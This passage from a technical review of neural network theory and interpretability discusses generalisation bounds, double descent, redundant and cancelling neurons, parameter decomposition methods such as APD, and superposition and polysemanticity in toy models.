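Skalse accepted that this reduction isn't trivial, and said that a low λ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in real neural networks. Skalse and Murfet still disagreed about where to look for an explanation. Skalse wanted to study which functions random parameters produce, while Murfet thought the theory was most useful for explaining sudden changes during training. Another participant thought both underrated the difference between gradient descent and random sampling, since networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise the answers even when a general solution is available.

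### Why a simple function should predict well

A preference for simple functions only helps if simple functions are more likely to be right. Wilson bases this step on an old theorem. Before seeing any data, give each function h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most one. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / (2N))

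If a compressed file of C bits can describe h, P(h) can be about 2^(−C). The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound, so a huge network can have a strong guarantee if it compresses well.

If a network fits 50,000 training images in ten classes and compresses to 5,000 bits, its error on new images is at most about 19%, ignoring the small term with δ. But recording 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that fits them normally can't be compressed to much less than that. The bound then exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. In principle, this explains the contrast that Zhang and colleagues found, though 5,000 bits is very little for an image classifier. Wilson reports that refined versions of the bound give meaningful guarantees even for models with billions of parameters.

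Sterkenburg and colleagues think the newer explanations are still incomplete. The classical theory proves that a learner restricted to a small enough class of functions will have similar errors on training data and new data, whatever the data are like. The newer explanations instead concern the simplicity of a single function, and a function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept bounds like Wilson's as valid, but point out that such a bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible in the chosen language. Appealing to Occam's razor doesn't justify this assumption about the data.

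They are right about the logic, but there is evidence that the assumption holds for some common datasets. Louis cites an estimate that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, vary in only about 15 effective dimensions. Sterkenburg and colleagues themselves suggest that how people collect and organise data may help produce simple patterns. Neither point establishes a general law, and a network with the same preferences could do badly on other kinds of data.

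### What wider networks learn

When one class of functions contains another, the larger class's simplest exact fit to the training data is at least as simple as the smaller class's, provided that simplicity is measured the same way for both. A wide network can copy any narrow one by setting the outgoing weights of its extra neurons to zero, so widening a network never removes a simple solution, although training may not find it.

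Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, offers a small example in which more neurons lead to a simpler method. The network receives two numbers and has to output their absolute values, |x₁| and |x₂|, using one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. With three neurons, it found a convoluted approximation and made visible errors. With four, it found the natural solution:

|x₁| = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁), and likewise for x₂

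Fel presents this as an intuition, not a proof. The example does refute the idea that more parameters always mean a more complicated algorithm. But four is the minimal width for this task, because no three ReLU neurons can produce both absolute values exactly. The example therefore compares a network that is too small with one that is just large enough, and neither has surplus neurons.

In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024) compared wide and narrow versions of two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and of a small language model that classifies pairs of sentences. They define a network's features as the activations in its last hidden layer. A single narrow network has fewer features than a wide one, so they pooled many narrow networks, trained from different random starts, until the pool had at least as many parameters as the wide network.

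They then used linear regression to predict the wide network's features from the pooled ones. When the narrow networks had less than half the full width, the predictions were worse than those from a second wide network with a different random start. A wide network's features were also poor predictors of those in networks an eighth or a sixteenth as wide, so wide and narrow networks had each learned some features that the other lacked.

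Duzgun and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the narrow networks' pooled features. It became more accurate when they added the part of the wide network's features that the pool couldn't predict. Adding the narrow networks' distinctive features to the wide network's didn't improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

They built an artificial task to show how this can happen. Each input hides five signs, s₁ to s₅, among random noise. Each sign is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of

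s₁ + s₂ + s₃s₄s₅

Networks with 100 or 250 neurons in the first layer reached about 74% accuracy on new inputs, while networks with 10,000 or more reached 100%. A network that uses only s₁ can be right 75% of the time. But the signs s₃, s₄ and s₅ are useful only together, because any two of them give no information about the product. In a narrow network, few neurons respond to these signs at the start, and weight decay switches those neurons off before they become useful. A wide network starts with enough of these neurons that some stay active.

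In this task, the larger network learned the correct function, which was more complicated than the rule the narrow networks followed. The narrow networks fit only about 75% of the training examples. So a larger network can predict better because it has found a pattern too complex for a smaller one to learn.

### The dispute over double descent

Participants in an online forum on AI safety have debated whether double descent shows that larger models are simpler. Those who think it does argue that all models past the interpolation threshold fit the training data, yet larger ones predict better. If training prefers simple functions, the larger models must do better because they can fit the data exactly in more ways, which lets training find a simpler fit. The argument's main defender limits the claim to models that reach zero training error on the same dataset. He expects larger models to be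 simpler only in their "essential complexity", not in their raw weights, which contain a lot of random noise.

One critic countered that if larger models are obviously more complex, then double descent is evidence that something other than simplicity improves their predictions. Nobody in the debate had measured the simplicity of the functions directly, so the inference that larger models learn simpler functions depends on the assumption that better prediction comes from greater simplicity.

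Another objection was that "simple" covers different properties. A tall square wave, which jumps back and forth between two values, has a short description but isn't smooth, while a gently wandering random curve is smooth but needs a long description. Small weights tend to favour smooth functions, which don't necessarily have short descriptions.

A third group of objections concerned other possible causes. A wide network may average over many random neurons, as a random forest averages over many decision trees, making its predictions less dependent on chance. One early sceptic accepted double descent after seeing the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, and later came to favour variance, the part of the error due to this kind of chance, as the explanation. He had also asked why a preference for simple functions should help only past the threshold when it acts throughout training. The regression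 with two examples suggests a possible answer. Only one exact fit exists at the threshold, so a preference for simpler fits cannot change the result.

The sceptic also expected the most powerful models to train on so much data that they never fit it exactly. If so, we could learn little about them from double descent among models that do fit their data exactly.

Despite these objections, a larger network can learn a simpler function than a smaller one that also fits the same dataset, and the regression with an unrelated third input shows one way this can happen. The evidence doesn't support a general rule, since the gain depends on the architecture, the data and the measure of simplicity, and it concerns only the function the network learns. When the third input was a copy of the first, the model made exactly the same predictions but had three weights to interpret instead of two.

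## Copied, cancelling and unused weights in trained wide networks

Surplus neurons can add weights to a neural network in the same way, without changing its function. Take a function that two neurons can compute:

f(x) = 2σ(x₁ + x₂) − 3σ(x₁ − 2x₂)

A network with six neurons computes the same function with these weights:

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.5 | copy of the first original neuron |
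| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | copy of the first original neuron |
| 3 | (1, −2) | −3 | second original neuron |
| 4 | (4, 1) | 7 | cancels neuron 5 |
| 5 | (4, 1) | −7 | cancels neuron 4 |
| 6 | (−2, 5) | 0 | unused |

The narrow network has 6 weights and the wide one has 18, but they produce the same output for every input, whatever the activation function. Neurons 4 and 5 have the largest outgoing weights, but their contributions cancel. Deleting only neuron 4 would change the output a great deal, because nothing would then cancel neuron 5. An analyst who tested the neurons one at a time could easily mistake these two for the most important.

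Two rules remove the redundant neurons from this network. The first merges neurons that have the same incoming weights and adds their outgoing weights. The second deletes any neuron whose outgoing weight is zero. Here the first rule merges neurons 1 and 2, and merges neurons 4 and 5 into one neuron with an outgoing weight of zero. The second rule then deletes that neuron and neuron 6. Şimşek and colleagues call a network irreducible when neither rule applies.

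### What the surplus neurons of trained students do

Training does produce copied, cancelling and unused neurons. Şimşek and colleagues examined the 50 students of width ten that had learned a four-neuron teacher with losses below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of the 500 hidden neurons either copied a teacher neuron or belonged to a group that contributed nothing to the output. Among the neurons in these groups, 34 had an outgoing weight of zero, 54 belonged to cancelling pairs, and others formed larger cancelling groups.

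Each student needs only four neurons, so the two rules can remove 300 of the 500 neurons without changing what any student computes. The students have two and a half times as many weights as the teacher but all compute the teacher's function, so part (b), the claim that larger networks reach more complex solutions, is true here only of the weights.

The result depends on a specially chosen activation function, the sum of a softplus and a steeper sigmoid. Common activation functions allow redundancy that the two rules miss. For both softplus and ReLU,

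σ(z) − σ(−z) = z

so two neurons with opposite incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights compute a linear function. Now take three such pairs, with incoming weights ±u, ±v and ±(u + v), and give the last pair the opposite sign. Their total output is

u·x + v·x − (u + v)·x = 0

No two of these six neurons need share their incoming weights, and none has an outgoing weight of zero, but together they do nothing.

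Martinelli and colleagues (2023) catalogued these further possibilities. A student can learn a teacher neuron with the signs of all its incoming weights flipped and use other neurons to supply the missing linear part. In a network with biases, a neuron whose incoming weights are zero adds a constant, which another bias can cancel. A ReLU neuron may bend the output only outside the region where the data lie, so that it is linear or zero on every example. For most activation functions, the data therefore determine a neuron's incoming weights only up to a change of sign or scale.

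### Recovering the teacher from several students

If a student reaches a loss of exactly zero, sorting its neurons is almost trivial. Larger students stop slightly short of zero, which leaves approximate copies of the teacher's neurons among surplus neurons that point in arbitrary directions. Martinelli and colleagues' method, Expand-and-Cluster, separates the two by comparing students that started from different random weights:

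1. Train students of increasing width until one reaches nearly zero loss.
2. Train several students of that width on the teacher's outputs, to the lowest loss possible.
3. Collect the incoming weights of all their first-layer neurons and group similar ones into clusters. Copies of a teacher neuron recur from student to student and form large clusters, whereas surplus neurons mostly do not. Discard small or poorly aligned clusters and replace each remaining one with a single neuron. In a deeper network, repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next layer.
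4. Fine-tune the reconstructed network.

They tested the method on 150 artificial teachers with two, four or eight hidden neurons, designed to be hard to learn. With students four times as wide as the teacher, it recovered 118 teachers to within rounding error, 111 of them with the right number of neurons. For one four-neuron teacher, none of 20 students of the same width reached zero loss, but the method recovered the teacher from students at least twice as wide. Most failures came from teachers with many neurons per input, whose students had not reached a low enough loss. In this set-up, surplus neurons made the minimal network easier to find and could be removed afterwards.

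The method also worked fairly well on networks trained on images. For one network with 256 hidden neurons, trained on MNIST, the reconstruction had less than 1% too many neurons. But across 15 such networks, five reconstructions were more than 10% too large. The reconstruction of a 64-neuron ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10 had about 123 neurons, perhaps partly because ReLU networks have the most symmetries of those studied.

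Martinelli and colleagues also tried three pruning methods, including the one from the lottery ticket experiments. None reached both a low loss and the teacher's size. Methods that delete individual weights do not merge copies of a neuron.

Expand-and-Cluster has so far recovered only small networks, because training larger students to a low enough loss takes too much computation. It needs the teacher's numerical outputs, not just the most probable class. Nobody knows in general how many inputs the students must be trained on, or which ones. The students are also all trained to match the same function, the teacher's, whereas networks trained directly on a finite dataset can fit the data with different functions, so their neurons may not form matching clusters.

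### Redundancy that depends on the data

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that degeneracy, the freedom to change a network's parameters without changing what it computes, is a central obstacle to reverse-engineering networks. Because of this freedom, a particular set of weights reflects both the structure of the computation and accidents of training.

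The simplest example comes from the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. An attention head in a transformer copies information from one position in a text to another. One matrix, W_V, selects what to copy, and another, W_O, converts it into the form that the head adds at the destination. The output depends on the two matrices only through their product, W_O W_V, so they can change without affecting the output as long as the product stays the same. This is the same freedom that the linear networks in the first section have, and it exists in heads of any size. Researchers know this and study the product.

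Other degeneracies are harder to notice because they depend on the data. Bushnaq and colleagues describe three sources.

**Dependent activations.** Let hⱼ(x) be the activation of neuron j in some layer, and suppose that

Σⱼ cⱼhⱼ(x) = 0 for every training input x

where the cⱼ are fixed numbers that aren't all zero. Any neuron in the next layer can add a multiple of the cⱼ to its incoming weights without receiving a different input. If the next layer has 100 neurons, this one relation creates 100 free directions in parameter space. Two copied neurons are a special case, with h₁(x) − h₂(x) = 0.

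**Dependent gradients.** Let pⱼ be the input to neuron j before activation. If some combination of small changes to the pⱼ never affects the network's output, the weights that produce this combination can vary. The simplest case is an unused neuron, whose input has no effect downstream. This argument covers only small changes, and higher-order effects can remove some of the apparent freedom.

**Synchronised ReLUs.** Suppose two ReLU neurons are switched on by exactly the same training inputs. When they are on, their joint contribution is a₁p₁ + a₂p₂, and

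a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ = a₁(p₁ + ½p₂) + (a₂ − ½a₁)p₂

If two ReLU neurons switch on for the same training inputs, the first can add half of the second's incoming weights to its own, provided the second's outgoing weight changes to compensate. Both neurons still switch on for the same training inputs, and the network's output on them stays the same. An analyst who studied the first neuron's incoming weights would therefore be studying an arbitrary mixture of the two neurons' weights. A group of s such synchronised neurons gives up to s² independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output on the training data, of which s are the usual rescalings of single ReLU neurons.

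The first source becomes unavoidable once a layer has more neurons than there are examples. A layer's activations on N examples span at most N dimensions, so a layer of 1,000 neurons has at least 400 independent linear relations among its activations on 600 examples. This is redundancy in the data sense of overparameterisation, and it arises even if no two neurons resemble each other.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect exact dependence or exact synchronisation to be common in real networks, and they don't regard their list as complete. They also suggest that degeneracy may have a benefit, because all else being equal it should be greater in networks made of separate modules, which are easier to study one at a time. If two parts of a network don't interact, changing the parameters of one can't remove the freedom to change the other's without affecting the loss. Interaction can remove this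 freedom, as with the loss w₁²w₂², where either parameter can move away from zero alone without raising the loss, but not both together. The argument is tentative because it leaves out parameter changes that alter how the modules are connected without affecting the loss.

### Counting the parameters that matter

To measure this freedom, Bushnaq and colleagues needed a different loss. Two networks can have the same training loss while making different mistakes, so a flat region of the ordinary loss may contain different functions. They defined the behavioural loss, which compares each setting θ with the trained network's own parameters θ*:

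L_B(θ) = (1/N) Σₖ ‖f(xₖ; θ) − f(xₖ; θ*)‖²

The behavioural loss is zero only if the two networks give the same output on every training input. The trained network is always a global minimum of its own behavioural loss, even if its training stopped early.

The next step is to decide how small a difference to ignore. Trained networks contain noise as well as structure, and in some networks that have learned modular addition, removing parts even improves the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings near θ* with a behavioural loss below ε. The effective parameter count at noise scale ε is

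N_eff(ε) = 2ε · d log V(ε)/dε

which is twice the learning coefficient, except that ε stays at a chosen value and doesn't shrink to zero. Suppose one parameter w contributes 0.01w² + w⁴ to the loss. The two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. If ε is much smaller than that, the quadratic term dominates and w counts as one parameter. If ε is much larger, the quartic term dominates and w counts as half a parameter. Choosing ε is an open problem, though Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing it on the variation between training runs.

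They conjecture that a description free of all this redundancy would need N_eff(ε) parameters. The width-five student with one unused neuron shows that this can't be exactly right. Its effective count is 13, twice the learning coefficient calculated earlier, but the four-neuron teacher computes the same function with 12 weights. The count is one too high because the unused neuron's outgoing weight has to stay at zero. It is still much closer to the teacher's size than the plain count of 15.

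### Choosing better coordinates

If the weights are an arbitrary choice among equivalents, one remedy is to describe the network in a way that doesn't depend on the choice. Bushnaq and colleagues propose the interaction basis, which replaces the neurons of each layer with new directions. The method removes directions along which the activations never vary, rescales the rest, and rotates them to line up with their effect on the output. It then drops any direction that has no effect. Apart from some special cases, invertible linear changes to a layer's coordinates don't change the result. The derivation assumes that activations and gradients vary independently and that different layers can be treated separately.

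Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a version that measures each direction's effect on the next layer. They compared it with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not the network uses them.

The method did best on small networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. In each layer, one direction accounted for nearly all of the separation between animals and vehicles, while principal component analysis spread this distinction over several directions. Setting the direction to its average value for each image's correct category, animal or vehicle, raised accuracy over the ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the direction was interpreted correctly. On modular addition, the method discarded more irrelevant directions than principal component analysis, but the remaining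 ones weren't consistently easier to interpret.

The method failed on language models. In GPT-2 small, four directions clearly tracked the position of a word in the text, but most others had no clear meaning, and principal component analysis gave similar results. The new basis can't have more directions than the layer has dimensions, so if a language model stores more features than that, the basis can't give each feature its own direction, however much degeneracy the method removes.

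### Splitting the weights into parts

Later methods drop this limit by splitting the weights themselves into parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, or APD. It treats all the weights of a network as one long list θ* and searches for components P₁, P₂, … of the same length that meet three requirements:

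- The components add up to θ*.
- On any one input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Each component is simple, which in practice means that its weight matrices have low rank.

The method relies on degeneracy that varies between inputs, because a weight that matters for one input may not matter for another. It uses the second requirement to find directions in parameter space that can be switched off on part of the data.

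The team tested APD on small networks for which they thought they knew the right answer. One network passes five inputs through a layer with two dimensions and then reconstructs them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has five columns, one for each input. Most inputs are zero at any given time, and if only the third is active, only the third column matters. The five columns should therefore be the right components. APD's components matched the columns' directions almost perfectly but were about 11% too short. In another network, which computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, APD found a component for each function even though each function used several neurons.

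APD takes a lot of compute because every component is as large as the whole network. The user also has to guess in advance how many components an average input needs. The result depends partly on how the network arranges its computation. If one network computes something in a single layer and another spreads the same computation over two, APD may rate the two-layer version as less simple.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation needed by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. Each subcomponent is the product of two lists of numbers. It measures how strongly the layer's input points in one direction and adds that amount of another direction to the output.

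 In symbols, the piece is uvᵀ, and it turns an input h into (v·h)u.

One such piece can cover two copied neurons, because both have the same incoming weights w. The piece has v = w and u = (1, 1), however training divided the outgoing weight between the copies. A cancelling pair also fits into one piece, and scaling that piece never changes the output.

The 2025 method also trains a small network to predict how important each subcomponent is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, and penalises any resulting change in the output. Researchers do not have to guess the number of active components in advance. On the network with five inputs, the recovered columns were less than 1% too short.

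On the network with 100 functions, APD split the output matrix into about 100 components, one for each function, while the new method treated the whole matrix as a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) think APD was wrong because of a badly chosen setting. They had originally considered both answers possible, so the correct decomposition wasn't obvious even in a network built for the purpose.

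*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended this approach to small transformers. It also describes a parallel method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which looks for sparsely used directions by reconstructing each example's gradient instead of the weights.

### Decomposing a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. In their version, some of the scaling factors come from an adversarial search for the combination that damages the output most.

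The stricter test detects subcomponents that cancel each other. If two cancel on some input, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts at once could miss them. Removing only one would change the output, so the 2026 method counts both as important, and an explanation has to include them.

The team allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but training used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of these mattered at any one position in a text, and many responded to recognisable kinds of input. The team also used the subcomponents to edit by hand how the model predicts words about emotions.

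The next table shows how well the subcomponents reproduce the model. The last column gives the fraction of the original training run that the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Weights in use | Loss on new text | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
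| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A small rise in loss can mean a large drop in ability, because the last part of training improves the loss only slightly. The important subcomponents alone perform like a model that has completed about a tenth of its training. In the adversarial test, the model's predictions had changed moderately after 20 steps of searching for harmful scaling factors, and after 160 steps they had little relation to the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but they describe the decomposition as "clearly not at all robust" at that level.

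The paper also compares its method with transcoders, which replace a layer with a simpler network trained to imitate it. When each method was trained on its usual objective, the subcomponents reproduced the model better than transcoders with the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective, although the transcoders did worse on objectives they hadn't been trained for.

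None of these decomposition experiments varied a network's width while holding its behaviour fixed. They show that researchers can find readable parts in tangled weights, but they don't measure how much of the tangling comes from surplus parameters.

### When the redundancy can be removed exactly

Exact copies, cancelling groups and unused neurons can be removed without changing the network's output on any input. The longer description they create is only an inconvenience, because anyone who finds the redundancy can recover the shorter one.

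Other redundancy depends on the data. In the layer with 1,000 neurons and 600 examples, the activations of at least 400 neurons on those examples are linear combinations of the other neurons' activations. One could disconnect these 400 and adjust the remaining neurons' outgoing weights so that the network's outputs on all 600 examples stay the same. On a new input, the linear relations may fail, and the smaller network's output may differ from the original's. The two networks then compute different functions, so an explanation of the smaller one may not apply to the original.

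Approximate copies are usually harmless. Suppose two softplus neurons each have an outgoing weight of 0.5, and their pre-activations differ by 0.1. Replacing them with one neuron that has their average incoming weights and an outgoing weight of 1 changes the output by at most about 0.0003.

Approximate cancellation can be much more important. Take two neurons with outgoing weights A and −A and incoming weights w + d and w, where d is small. Their joint output is

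A[σ((w + d)·x) − σ(w·x)] ≈ A(d·x)σ′(w·x)

If A is 1,000 and d·x is 0.001, this is about σ′(w·x), which for softplus can be anything between 0 and 1. Together the neurons compute a function that neither could compute alone, so merging them would delete it, even though they look like a cancelling pair. Training produces such pairs in the channels to infinity described earlier. Similar incoming weights therefore don't prove that a neuron is redundant. The analyst also has to check how large the outgoing weights are and what the neurons compute together.

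## Neurons that respond to several features, and whether more width separates them

Even after copied, cancelling and unused neurons are removed, many of the remaining ones are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several features. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with part (b), the claim that larger networks reach more complex solutions, which people find harder to interpret. If neurons are hard to read because features outnumber them, a wider network has room to give each feature its own neuron and should be easier to read. Whether it is easier in practice depends on how many features the network has to store and how training assigns them to neurons.

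Researchers noticed the problem long before they had a theory of it. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* traces the observation to 2013 work by Szegedy and colleagues, who found that single neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced the small network that APD later split into its columns. It compresses a list of features x into h = Wx and reconstructs the list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so column wᵢ of W is the direction that stores feature i. Suppose there are three features and two dimensions, the bias b is zero, and the columns have length one and point 120° apart:

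w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two columns is −½. The table shows what happens when each feature is either present (1) or absent (0).

| Features present | Values before ReLU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| The first | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| The first and second | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The decoder recovers a feature exactly if it occurs alone, and at half strength if it occurs with one other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that no decoder could distinguish an input with all three features from an empty one, because both give h = 0.

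If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, the expected squared error is

3p²(1 − p)·½ + p³·3 = 1.5p²(1 + p)

The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always guess the average value, p, for the third, which has an expected error of p(1 − p). Sharing is better whenever p is below ⅓. At p = 0.01, sharing has an error of 0.00015, compared with 0.0099 for the alternative, so it reduces the error by a factor of about 65. At p = ½, sharing is worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.25.

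The ReLU is essential because it sets the values of −½ to zero. Elhage and colleagues show that without it, storing more features than dimensions never helps. In one experiment, they trained the network on five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, it stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

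When features share neurons, single neurons are harder to interpret. In the triangle above, the first dimension responds to all three features, and the second responds to two of them with opposite signs.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored at right angles in two dimensions. Rotating both directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. An activation function in the hidden layer tends to discourage such rotations because it acts on each neuron separately.

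### How a wider layer fills up

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out which features share dimensions when there are too few. They define the capacity of a feature, the fraction of a dimension that it takes up, as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

A feature has a capacity of 1 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, and its capacity falls as its overlap with them grows. Each feature in the triangle has a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The capacities in a layer add up to at most its number of dimensions, and the triangle's three capacities add up to 2, the limit for two dimensions.

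They then found the best allocation for a network that squares its hidden values and has to compute Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and k is the average of xᵢ⁴, known as the kurtosis. Rare features have a high kurtosis. If a feature is zero 99% of the time and otherwise takes one of two opposite values, k is 100. For k above 3, there is a threshold τ such that

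- a feature with importance above τ gets a whole dimension;
- a feature with importance between 2τ/(k − 1) and τ shares dimensions with others;
- a feature with lower importance gets no capacity at all.

If k is 3 or less, no feature shares.

Adding dimensions lowers τ. With k = 100 and τ = 1, features with an importance between about 0.02 and 1 share dimensions. If a wider layer lowers τ to 0.5, the features between 0.5 and 1 get dimensions of their own. But features between about 0.01 and 0.02, which the narrower layer did not represent, now start sharing dimensions.

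If there is a long tail of less important features, the proportion of features that share dimensions can stay the same however wide the layer gets. Suppose the i-th most important feature has importance 1/i. By these formulas, a layer with 400 dimensions gives about 100 features a dimension each, and nearly 4,900 others share the remaining 300. Doubling the width to 800 dimensions doubles both groups of features, so the layer stores twice as many features but has the same number per dimension.

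Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. As long as features far outnumbered dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned. Extra width therefore separates features only when few useful ones are left to learn.

Elhage and colleagues use a working definition of a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. Under this definition, some width must be enough, so the definition can't count as evidence that widening a network will separate its features. It also doesn't specify how much width is sufficient.

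### More neurons for a fixed set of features

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tested the effect of width on a task with 512 known features, each present in one example out of 64. A fixed random projection compressed the features into 64 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer had to recover the features. They called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when the features were shown one at a time.

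Wider networks reached a lower loss until they had about as many neurons as features. Beyond 512 neurons the loss barely improved, and extra width mostly added monosemantic neurons. The *proportion* of monosemantic neurons, however, peaked at one neuron per feature. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would have raised that proportion in the largest networks.

For an analyst, having a monosemantic neuron for every feature may matter more than the proportion of neurons that are monosemantic. One network with 1,024 neurons came close to this. It had exactly one monosemantic neuron for 503 of the 512 features, two for 5 features, and nearly monosemantic neurons for the other 4. The neurons in each pair differed, and together they distinguished a feature that was really present from one that only seemed present because of interference from other features.

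Even the most monosemantic networks had a small group of highly polysemantic neurons, about as many as the 64 inputs. Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons mainly compute a linear function that adjusts the network's confidence in its output. Researchers can therefore explain these neurons as a group, even though they are hard to interpret individually.

Width alone didn't determine how many neurons were monosemantic. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss when trained at different learning rates, but those trained at higher rates had far more monosemantic neurons. These neurons had negative biases, which cut off weak interference from other features. Starting every bias at about −1 produced mostly monosemantic networks at all the learning rates tested, with a similar loss. The extra neurons made a readable solution possible without reducing accuracy, but ordinary training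 didn't always produce it.

The benefit also has limits. When the team raised the frequency of the features until about 128 were present at once, twice the number of inputs, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. On a harder task that required computing absolute values, negative starting biases alone didn't produce monosemantic networks, although more monosemantic networks had a lower loss. Extra neurons also require more computation, and leaving out connections at random to reduce it greatly increased the loss.

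This is good evidence against part (b) as a general rule, because it holds the task fixed and varies the width. But the team knew there were 512 features, so they could tell when the network had enough neurons, whereas nobody knows how many features a language model has.

### Features that share a neuron by accident

A neuron can become polysemantic even when the network has enough neurons for every feature to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. By chance, the random initial weights may connect two features most strongly to the same neuron, and training then strengthens both connections.

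An earlier report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, gives the argument in detail for a version of the toy network with n features, at least as many neurons (m ≥ n), and no biases. Each input contains exactly one feature. The training loss penalises hidden activity with strength β, which favours solutions that use few neurons per feature.

Let wᵢₖ be the weight that connects feature i to neuron k. Apart from constant factors and interference from other features, its size changes at the rate

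(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)|wᵢₖ| − β

Weights larger than β/(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) grow, and smaller ones shrink. As the length of wᵢ approaches one, this threshold rises and more weights fall below it, until only one is left. The remaining weight is usually the one that was largest at the start, so which neuron represents the feature depends on chance.

Two features collide if the same neuron has the largest starting weight for both. Whichever neuron the first feature favours, the second favours the same one with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and expected values add up even when events aren't independent, so

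expected number of collisions = n(n − 1) / (2m)

Training separates some of these colliding features. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature partly activates the other's output. This raises the loss, and the neuron stops representing at least one of the features. If the signs are opposite, the interference is negative and the final ReLU removes it, so training does not separate the features. The signs are opposite half the time, which leaves about n(n − 1)/(4m) polysemantic neurons.

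| Neurons (m), for 256 features | Expected polysemantic neurons | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 16,384 | 1 | 0.006% |

Experiments with 256 to 4,096 neurons agreed well with the formula. Doubling the number of neurons halves the number of polysemantic ones and quarters their share. But removing nearly all of them takes on the order of n² neurons, which would be hundreds of billions for a network with a million features.

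Readers of *Incidental polysemanticity* questioned how far the result extends. One expected it to depend heavily on the rule that two features never occur together. If they sometimes did, sharing a neuron would cause errors, so he predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but an experiment should vary how often they do. The same reader doubted that the penalty on activity was needed, but without it the hidden space has no preferred axes, so counting the features on each neuron would mean little.

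Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons' activity can have the same effect as the penalty. Shi and colleagues say that the mechanism also appears in trained models, though the proofs cover only simplified ones.

The earlier report also suggests neuron splitting as a remedy. One would split a neuron that represents two features into equal halves, add a little noise to their incoming weights, and resume training in the hope that each half takes over one feature.

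*Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, reports that polysemantic structure in large language models isn't random and carries over between architectures and training methods. It describes the shared associations as stable but not fully intelligible. Chance therefore can't fully explain which features a neuron mixes in these models. If chance alone decided, separately trained models would mix different features.

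### Storing examples instead of features

When data are scarce, a network may not store features at all. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of toy network on datasets of different sizes. The inputs had 10,000 features, each absent 99.9% of the time, and the hidden layer had two dimensions.

When the network was trained on few examples, the columns of W were scattered irregularly, and nobody could have read the features from them. But when the team plotted the hidden activations for each training example, the points formed a regular polygon, with each example represented by its own direction.

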